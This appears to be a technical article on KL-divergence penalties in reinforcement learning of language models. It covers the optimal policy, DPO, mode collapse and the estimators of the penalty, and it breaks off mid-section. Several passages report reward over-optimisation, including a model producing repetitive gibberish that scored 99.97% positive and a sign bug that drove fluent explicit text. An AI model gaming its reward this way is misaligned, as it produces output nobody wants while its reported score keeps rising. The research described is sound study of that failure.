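# Penalties for departing from a reference model in reinforcement learning of language models

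## What is a penalty for leaving the reference model?

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates responses to prompts, a reward function scores each response, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. This process can change the model a great deal, and sometimes the model learns to produce text that scores well but that nobody would want to read. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and subtract from each score a penalty that grows as training makes the response more likely than it is under the reference model. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular restraint on such training as of 2026.

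### Probabilities, rewards and updates

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x:

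π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. For a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, it is less than 10⁻³⁰, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The small size of the product doesn't matter here, because the penalty depends only on how one model's probability for a response compares with another's.

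In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. π stands for the policy being trained, and π_ref for the reference model.

The reward r(x,y) usually comes from either a reward model or a program that checks the response. A reward model is a second neural network that predicts human judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a network to give the chosen one the highest score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank between four and nine responses, and fitted the scores so that the difference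 between two of them gives the log-odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. A reward from a program is called a verifiable reward. The program might compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known one or run unit tests on code, and it typically returns 1 or 0. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book that the rest of the training loop stays the same.

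A policy-gradient update then turns rewards into changes in the model's parameters θ:

change in θ ∝ A(x,y) · ∇θ log π(y|x)

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more likely. The factor A, the advantage, measures how far the response's reward is above or below the average. Suppose a policy gives four answers to a maths problem and only the first is correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the first answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. The update raises the probability of the first answer and lowers the probability of the others. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the prompt would have contributed nothing to the update.

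The common algorithms for these updates are proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an extra network to estimate the average, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which takes the average from a group of responses to the same prompt. Both use the clipping rule from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which removes the incentive to push a token's probability outside a narrow band around its value under the sampler, the slightly older copy of the policy that generated the text. Clipping does not limit the policy's distance from the reference model, because the sampler is updated during training and small changes can accumulate.

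### The log-ratio and the penalised reward

The log-ratio of a token or a response is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero where the two models agree, positive where training has made the text more likely, and negative where training has made it less likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a log-ratio of one nat means that the text is about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The penalised reward subtracts the log-ratio, multiplied by a penalty coefficient β:

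R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The coefficient acts as an exchange rate. It fixes how much task reward a response must earn to pay for each nat of departure.

Suppose we are training a policy to give cheerful answers. The prompt is "How was the film?", and the policy gives a four-token response, "It was absolutely wonderful". The sum below uses invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability under π | Probability under π_ref | Log-ratio (nats) |
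|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.22 |
| was | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| absolutely | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| wonderful | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Whole response | 0.108 | 0.0084 | 2.55 |

The response is 12.8 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and the natural logarithm of 12.8 is 2.55. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × 2.55, or about 0.13. If the reward model scored the response at 1.20, the policy learns from a reward of 1.07. Most of the penalty comes from the word "absolutely", which is eight times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. In this calculation, the reference model only supplies probabilities for tokens that the policy has already chosen.

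The first token has a negative log-ratio, so the formula slightly increases the reward. The same can happen with a whole response. If training has halved a response's probability, its log-ratio is −0.69, and at β = 0.05 the formula adds 0.035 to its reward on the rare occasions when the policy produces it.

### Why the average cannot be negative

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of such log-ratios. The usual penalty rests on the reverse KL, which averages over text that the policy itself generates:

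KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over y sampled from π

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Their log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92. The second is larger in magnitude, but the policy samples that response only one time in five, so the average is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19 nats.

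For any pair of models, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref), averaged over the policy's samples, is at least zero. To see why, let u be π_ref/π. The average of u over the policy's samples is the sum of the reference model's probabilities for the responses the policy can produce, which is at most 1. Since log u is at most u − 1 for every positive u, the average of log u is at most zero. The log-ratio is −log u, so its average is at least zero. It equals zero only when the two models give every response the same probability.

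The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages log[π_ref/π] over text sampled from the reference model. In the two-response example it is 0.22 nats, close but not equal to the reverse value. This asymmetry is one reason why KL is not a true distance, although practitioners often speak of "KL distance". The difference can be much larger. If the policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the forward KL rises to 2.76 nats, because half of the reference model's samples are now text that the policy almost never produces. The reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, because the policy rarely samples the response it has dropped. If the two models' probabilities are exchanged, the two KL values swap. Reverse KL therefore penalizes the policy more for taking up text that the reference model makes improbable than for giving up text that the reference model would have produced.

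### Origin of the penalty

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises its reward minus a penalty for deviating from a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy, and then trained the original further with rewards for following rules of music theory. Their objective was the expected reward, divided by a constant c, minus the reverse KL from the frozen copy, so c had the role that β has now. The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost nothing. They kept the frozen copy in the objective because they thought their rules did not fully describe a good melody, and they wanted the network to retain what it had learned from real songs.

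Ziegler and colleagues extended the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and to rewards learned from human choices. They used the penalised reward given above, with β either fixed or adjusted during training to hold the KL near a target. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the same formula for summaries of Reddit posts. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Their reference was GPT-3 after supervised training on example answers from labelers, and they applied the penalty at every token. Lambert reports that developers now tend to use a small fixed coefficient or, in many recipes built on verifiable rewards, no penalty, and that those training tool-using agents have become more concerned with drift from the sampler.

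### What the penalty is for

Staying close to the reference model is useful only because that model already does some things well, most visibly writing readable text. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a continuation, and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. When they trained a model without the penalty, using only a sentiment classifier's score as the reward, it answered unrelated story openings with the same string, "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Samples of this kind averaged a score equivalent to 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness still produced gibberish, so the reference model's probabilities, and not variety alone, had kept the text readable. The failure is clear, though the evidence is a page of samples from one artificial reward.

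An accident in the same project shows the limit of this benefit, since a penalty of this kind can keep text fluent whatever content the reward favours. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty in a way that made training seek the worst-rated text while still favouring natural language. Labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent English.

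A second argument for the penalty is that the reward model's scores are unreliable for text very different from its training data, which consisted of comparisons between samples mostly from the reference model or something close to it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two purposes for the penalty, one of which is to stop the policy from producing outputs too unlike those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues likewise added the penalty to reduce over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. The argument is weaker when a program checks the answer, because unusual working does not change whether a sum is correct. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation and links the penalty's smaller role in training with them to this difference.

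Developers also hope the penalty will preserve the model's earlier skills, but the early evidence is mixed. When Jaques and colleagues trained a network on the music rules alone, the average log-probability of its notes under the frozen copy fell to −3.65. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.026, roughly what a random choice among the 38 available actions would give. The versions with access to the frozen copy's probabilities all stayed above that level. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with the penalty, but it still became worse than GPT-3 at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates that raised the likelihood of the original pretraining text. Lambert cites later work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting of old tasks very closely followed the forward KL from the initial model, measured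 on the new task's prompts (R² = 0.96). That result does not show whether a reverse-KL penalty is the best way to limit drift from the initial model.

The last reason for the penalty is that it keeps responses varied. The penalty has two terms, +β log π_ref(y|x) and −β log π(y|x). *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that the first rewards text that is likely under the original model, and therefore fluent, while the second rewards text that is unlikely under the policy itself, which encourages the policy to spread probability over many responses. Without these terms, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, a failure that *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls distribution collapse. With them, the ideal policy is a reweighted version of the reference model.

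How much variety the policy keeps depends on the penalty coefficient β. In the two-response example, a policy that gives up one response altogether diverges from the reference model by 0.69 nats, which at β = 0.05 reduces its reward by only 0.035. If the two responses' scores differ by more than 0.07, a policy that always gives the better response has a higher average reward, after the penalty, than one that keeps the reference model's even split.

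## What policy does the penalised reward ask for?

In the two-response example, when the scores differ by 0.07 and β = 0.05, always giving the better response earns about the same penalised reward as keeping the even split. The best policy gives the better response 80% of the time. A short formula gives the best policy for any reward, reference model and penalty coefficient.

### The optimal policy

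Training tries to maximise the average penalised reward for a prompt x:

J(π) = average of r(x,y) over y sampled from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy that maximises J is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), which grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". The result is older than language models, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits it to Peters and colleagues (2010), among others.

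To prove it, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β · [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + log Z(x)]

Now put this expression in place of the reward in J. The penalty contributes −β · [log π − log π_ref], so the two log π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The highest possible value of J is therefore β · log Z(x), and only π* reaches it.

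The KL in the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, while KL(π ‖ π*) measures how far it still is from the optimum, π*. When training starts from the reference model, the penalty is initially zero and KL(π ‖ π*) is usually large.

The identity also ranks policies that fall short of the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that, in any set of policies, the one with the highest penalised reward has the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). This matters because a neural network cannot represent every distribution over texts. It is also impossible to calculate π* by listing the responses, because Z(x) sums over all of them, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of a hundred tokens.

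### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which we can call common, good and excellent. The reference model almost always gives the common one.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Reward | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.739 | 0.004 |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 0.201 | 0.057 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.939 |

At β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, which add up to Z = 1.219. Dividing each product by Z gives the fourth column. The excellent response is six times as likely as under the reference model, but still rare. At β = 0.2, the factors are 1, 148 and 22,026, and the excellent response has a probability of 94%.

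At β = 1, the optimal policy earns a penalised reward of log 1.219, or 0.198, while the unchanged reference model earns 0.110. A policy that always gives the excellent response earns 2 − 4.61 = −2.61, because the penalty for raising that response's probability from 1% to 100% is log 100 = 4.61 nats.

Between these two settings, at β of about 0.44, π* gives each response roughly a third of the probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive that two responses are equally likely under π* when the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. In a simulation with two good regions, where the rarer one had the higher reward, this condition gives a tie at β ≈ 0.132. The trained policy favoured the more common region at β = 0.15 and the rarer one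 at β = 0.10.

### What follows from the formula

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z(x) and gives the odds between them:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp([r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] / β)

The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the coefficient β only through the ratio r/β. Rewards of 0, 5 and 10 at β = 1 give the same optimal policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 0.2, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the optimal policy.

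If two responses have equal rewards, their relative probability is the same under π* as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. For example, if two correct solutions to a maths problem earn the same reward and the reference model produces one a hundred times as often as the other, π* does too.

If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses change by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This limit is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 500 million at β = 0.05. If the reference model makes a correct answer a million times less likely than a particular wrong one, the correct answer can overtake the wrong one only if β is below 0.072. When β is very small, the bound hardly restricts anything. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

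A response with zero probability under the reference model has zero probability under π*, however high its reward. Standard language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so a response rarely has a probability of exactly zero.

When the reward is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula also gives the accuracy of the optimal policy. If the reference model is correct with probability A, then π* is correct with probability

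A · exp(1/β) / [1 − A + A · exp(1/β)]

Dymetman calculates that for the optimal policy to be 90% accurate, β must be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β therefore sets a different target accuracy for a weak reference model than for a strong one, and he suggests choosing the accuracy and deriving β from it.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

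Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability distribution given evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility holds, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same form. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior.

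This reading is most natural when the reward is a log-probability. Suppose r is the log-probability that a reader finds a text inoffensive, and β = 1. Then π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that the reader finds them inoffensive. For any policy, the penalised reward is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reader finds a random text from the reference model inoffensive, and the gap between the two is KL(π ‖ π*). In statistics, approximating a posterior by raising such a bound is called variational inference. On this reading, β sets how strong the evidence is, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training with a strong penalty as a modest update.

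The Bayesian view also gives a way to sample from π* without training. In the three-response example, subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged and makes every exp(r/β) a number between 0 and 1, which can be used as the probability of keeping a response drawn from the reference model. At β = 1, this probability is 0.135 for a common response, 0.368 for a good one and 1 for an excellent one. The kept responses follow π* exactly. About one draw in six is kept at β = 1, and about one in 94 at β = 0.2. For long responses, the fraction kept can be far too low to be practical, which is one reason to train a policy that produces such text directly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to agents that users can only query as black boxes.

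Korbak and his co-authors think the main benefit of this view is that it separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. A trained model can go wrong because the target was bad or because training didn't reach it. They also suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training, since methods that minimise a different divergence from the same sort of target get comparable results. The algebra holds under either description, so it doesn't settle that question. They admit that their account doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the reference model in earlier experiments, and that it helps little in choosing β. The likelihood is also harder to interpret with an ordinary reward model, because nobody has established which event's log-probability the score represents.

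### The reward implied by a policy

The equation that solved for the reward in the proof has a practical use of its own. It can be written as

r(x,y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Any policy is therefore optimal for a reward equal to β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, plus a constant for each prompt. This reward is called the policy's implicit reward.

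Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the implicit reward to learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model. For each prompt, the training data contain one response that a labeler chose and one that the labeler rejected. DPO assumes, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they fitted their reward model, that the difference between two rewards gives the log-odds of the labeler's choice. The constant β · log Z(x) cancels in this difference, so nobody has to compute it. The loss for one pair is

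loss = −log σ(m), where m = β · [log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected one]

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) is the sigmoid function, which turns the margin m into a probability. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero, so σ(m) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the log-ratios become +0.69 and −0.69. At β = 0.1 the margin is then 0.14, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.53 and the loss is 0.63.

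The loss flattens as the margin grows. Its slope has a magnitude of 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs the policy already separates widely have little effect on later updates. At β = 0.1, a margin of 5 means the two log-ratios differ by 50 nats. But the slope never reaches zero. If labelers always choose the same one of two responses, a larger margin always lowers the loss, and no finite margin is optimal. The policy can then keep pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero until the updates become very small or training ends.

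DPO also constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +1 and −1 give the same margin as −1 and −3, although in the second case both responses have become less likely. Lambert describes a remedy by Pang and colleagues, who added a term that rewards the absolute likelihood of the chosen response.

DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with the penalty if there are unlimited comparisons covering all responses, the labelers' choices fit the log-odds assumption, and the model can represent π*.

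### Is mode collapse built into the objective?

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the formula for π* about whether the penalty preserves diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because π* gives a positive probability to every response that the reference model can produce. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that π* is collapsed under common settings, so even perfect training would lose diversity.

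Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. The proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* is correct, but its result allows a response to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, so low that no user would ever see it. GX-Chen and colleagues use a much stricter standard, counting a policy as diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability.

They describe two ways in which π* can fail this test. One is a small β combined with unequal rewards. The odds between two responses depend exponentially on the difference in their rewards, so a response that scores slightly higher can take nearly all the probability. This is collapse in the ordinary sense, since π* loses variety that the reference model had, and it is a serious problem if the small differences are noise in a reward model.

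The other arises when the rewards are equal. Since π* keeps the reference odds, a correct answer that was rare among the correct answers stays rare, and lowering β doesn't change that. The word "collapse" fits less well here, because π* keeps all the variety the reference model had among its correct answers, although it adds none.

Their paper also rejects the common explanation that variety is lost because minimising reverse KL makes a model "mode-seeking", so that it settles on one peak of the target and ignores the others. This happens when the model is too simple for the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. In their simulations with a flexible distribution, minimising either direction of KL recovered both peaks. They therefore attribute the lost variety to the target itself, which depends on the reward as much as on the penalty.

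By the same reasoning, a different reward can produce a varied target. If p is any distribution over the responses that the reference model can give, a reward of β · log[p(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] makes π* equal to p. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses such a reward to get a target with two separate peaks. Ordinary rewards score each response separately and give no credit for variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pull towards a few outcomes to maximising expected reward, and argues that the penalty only opposes this pull and needs careful tuning.

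GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward so that all responses that meet a chosen reward threshold are equally likely under π*. The anchor is whichever of these responses is most likely under the reference model. Each of the others receives the anchor's reward plus β times the amount by which the anchor's log-probability under the reference model exceeds its own. In the three-response example with a threshold of 1, the anchor is the good response. At β = 0.2, the excellent response receives 1 + 0.2 × log 9 = 1.44 instead of 2, which makes it as likely as the good one under π*. Because MARA removes any preference among responses that meet the threshold, it suits right-or-wrong rewards better than graded ones.

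### What training reaches

Training may produce a policy with little variety even when π* is varied. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up giving only one number. Most of those runs gave 1, which the base model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs ended up giving the two numbers about equally often.

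The paper presents this as support for its theory, but it also shows that training missed its target, π*. The two numbers earn equal rewards, so π* gives them in the base model's proportions. Unless those proportions were already extremely lopsided, the runs lost variety that π* would have kept. Any run that settled on 2 clearly missed the target, because 2 was the less likely number under the base model and π* would have kept it less likely. With a coefficient as small as 0.001, the penalty for dropping one of two equally likely answers is less than a thousandth of the reward for a correct answer, so it does little to correct a chance drift towards either number.

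Their more realistic test showed less collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations with a reward model and counted how many functionally distinct answers it gave to creative prompts. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two ordinary algorithms, and 4.14 after training with MARA and the reverse-KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so these differences could be noise. A measure of diversity based on meaning did fall, from 0.220 to about 0.19, and was no higher with MARA than with the ordinary algorithms.

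Dymetman examines the gap between target and result for right-or-wrong rewards. Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct earns the same expected reward, whether it gives one correct answer or thousands. With a penalty, as β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, which he calls the filtered model. Among policies that are always correct, it is the closest to the reference model in reverse KL. The filtered model keeps the reference odds among all the correct answers, so a small β does not make π* collapse in this setting.

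A language model may be unable to represent the filtered model. To match it, the language model would have to multiply each token's reference probability by a correction. The correction is the reference model's chance of finishing correctly after that token, divided by its chance before it. Computing this correction at every point in every possible response is much harder than memorising one correct answer.

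If the policy cannot match the filtered model, small coefficients favour accuracy over variety. Dymetman gives an example with five responses, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and gives the three correct responses in proportions similar to the filtered model's. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same response 88% of the time. Their reverse KLs from the reference model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The more accurate policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its penalty is 0.78β higher, so its penalised reward is higher whenever β is below about 0.064.

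He tested the argument on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 are correct. The reference model was correct about 35% of the time. The policy chose the third token based only on the second, so it could not represent the filtered model. At β = 0.5 the trained policy still used about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2 it gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one token three times, and at β = 0.1 it gave 97% to a single sequence.

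Other policies of the same restricted type came much closer to the filtered model, and Dymetman concludes that the objective itself caused the collapse. But the policy that best covered the filtered model's answers was correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model, so a policy this limited had to lose some variety to become accurate.

The last step, from three sequences to one, has a different cause. Gradient ascent failed to find a policy with a higher penalised reward. A policy that copies its first token twice is always correct and can still give three different sequences. If it gives them in the reference model's proportions, it is closer to the reference model than a policy that gives only one of them, so its penalised reward is higher at every β.

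When Dymetman removed the restriction, so that the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, training from the reference model with a small β still collapsed. The steep early gain in accuracy pulled the policy towards a single answer before it got near the optimum. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. He describes his general argument as a qualitative prediction, and an experiment with 27 sequences cannot establish how large either effect is in a real language model.

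## How is the penalty computed, and does it belong in the reward or the loss?

A run can also miss π* because its software computes the wrong gradient. Developers can't calculate the KL between two language models exactly over whole responses, so they estimate it from text the policy has just generated. Good estimates exist, but turning them into correct parameter updates is harder. One popular method pulls the policy towards a different optimum, another doesn't restrain it, and a third can push it away from the reference model.

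### Why developers estimate the KL

Calculating the KL exactly would require summing over every possible response, and, as with Z(x), there are far too many. But a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the KL over whole responses is a sum over positions. Each position contributes the KL between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over the text that the policy writes up to that point.

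Software can calculate the KL exactly at a single position, because the sum covers only the vocabulary, but doing this at every position takes a lot of memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* gives 130,000 to 260,000 tokens as the typical vocabulary of a modern model. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a response of 10,000 tokens requires 1.5 billion probabilities from each model. Most implementations keep only two probabilities per position, the ones that the policy and the reference model gave to the token the policy chose.

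### Three estimates from sampled text

John Schulman described three estimates of this kind in a 2020 blog post, and practitioners call them k1, k2 and k3. For a token or response y sampled from the policy, let u be π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). Then

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ · (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is simply the log-ratio, so its average over the policy's samples is the reverse KL by definition. Statisticians call an estimate with the right average unbiased. But individual values of k1 vary widely, and many are negative even though the KL cannot be.

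k3 adds u − 1 to k1. The average of u over the policy's samples is 1, as long as the policy can produce everything the reference model can, so this addition leaves the average unchanged. It usually reduces the variance, because u is small when the log-ratio is large, and the two parts partly cancel. k3 is also never negative, since log u is at most u − 1.

k2 is never negative either. Its average differs from the KL, but only slightly when the two models are close.

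The two-response example shows the differences. In it, the policy has moved from an even split to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a reverse KL of 0.193 nats.

| Estimate | Value for response 1 | Value for response 2 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.555 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.124 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.195 |

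The standard deviation of k1 is nearly three times the KL. k2 varies least but is 11% too low on average. k3 is correct on average, and its standard deviation is about a third of k1's.

In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found the same pattern with random distributions over 100 outcomes. k2 had a smaller mean squared error than k1 with few samples but a larger one with many, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. k3 was generally more accurate than k1, but this advantage can disappear when the policy samples a token whose probability it has reduced to nearly zero, because u is then very large.

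### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL, and an unbiased estimate of the value doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Write k(y) for k1 or k3. The KL is the sum of π(y|x) · k(y) over all responses, and both factors depend on the policy's parameters. The product rule therefore gives

∇KL = average of ∇k(y) + average of k(y) · ∇log π(y|x)

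where both averages are over text sampled from the policy. The average of ∇k(y) captures how the estimate changes for text that stays the same. The average of k(y) · ∇log π(y|x) captures how the policy's choice of text changes.

The gradient of the expected penalty generally has two terms, and each placement supplies only one of them. A penalty in the loss supplies ∇k(y), because automatic differentiation treats the sampled text as fixed. A penalty in the reward supplies k(y) · ∇log π(y|x), because the policy-gradient update treats the estimate k(y) as a fixed number.

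With k1 in the reward, the missing part averages to zero. The reference model is frozen, so ∇k1 is just ∇log π(y|x). Its average over the policy's samples is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. The remaining part, the average of the log-ratio times ∇log π(y|x), is the correct gradient of the reverse KL.

The same fact makes k1 useless in the loss. Its gradient is zero on average, so it adds noise to each update without restraining the policy. A larger β only increases the noise. The training logs might not reveal the mistake, because k1 is still an unbiased estimate of the KL.

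k2 in the loss works despite its biased value. The derivative of half the squared log-ratio is the log-ratio times ∇log π(y|x), exactly what k1 contributes in the reward. For a single draw from a distribution, k2 in the loss therefore gives the correct gradient.

GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* introduced it, puts k3 in the loss. The derivative of k3 is (1 − u) · ∇log π(y|x). The part without u averages to zero. In the other part, multiplying the policy's probability by u gives the reference model's probability, so the average over the policy's samples becomes an average over the reference model's samples:

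average of −u · ∇log π(y|x) over π = average of −∇log π(y|x) over π_ref = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL. The policy still moves towards the reference model, but training with a reward leads to a different optimum from π*. Tang and Munos call this restraint incidental, because all of it comes from the u − 1 term that k3 adds to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by any constant λ leaves the KL estimate unbiased but makes the restraint λ times as strong.

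Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that when k3 is in the reward, its average gradient is the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. When the two models are close, these gradients nearly cancel, so the penalty has almost no effect.

To see the effect of each choice, suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of response 1 over response 2. The policy gives response 1 a probability of 0.8, and the penalty should bring it back towards 0.5. A positive gradient in the table lowers this probability, because training subtracts the gradient from the parameter.

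| Estimate and placement | Gradient from response 1 | Gradient from response 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k1 in the loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.019 | −0.467 | −0.078 |

The last line has the wrong sign. The k3 penalty is 0.584 for response 2 and only 0.095 for response 1, so subtracting it from the reward makes response 2 even rarer. Because k3 is never negative, subtracting it can never raise the reward. Subtracting k1 would raise the reward for response 2, which has become less likely than under the reference model.

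The difference between forward and reverse KL matters more as the policy moves further from the reference model. When the policy gives response 1 a probability of 0.55, both gradients are about 0.050. At a probability of 0.999, the forward gradient is 0.499, about seventy times the reverse gradient of 0.007.

Tang and Munos tested the derivations on their distributions over 100 outcomes. When they trained a policy only to reduce its KL from a target, putting k1 in the loss made the KL rise, probably because the noise moved the parameters at random. Putting k3 in the loss reduced the KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, policies trained with the correct gradient got closer to π* as the number of samples per update grew. With k3 in the loss, more samples did not help, because the policy was converging to the optimum for the forward KL.

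They then trained Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition maths questions. With k1 in the loss, the policy moved furthest from the reference model for a given reward, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient for single tokens gave similar rewards at the same KL. They suggest this was because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that forward and reverse KL were nearly interchangeable.

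### How early tokens affect later ones

The derivations above treat y as a single draw, but a response is a sequence of tokens, each drawn given the ones before it. GRPO computes a penalty for every token and differentiates each penalty separately, which ignores how a token affects the text after it. Replacing k3 with k2 does not fix this.

The correct gradient for whole responses charges each token for its own log-ratio and for those of all later tokens:

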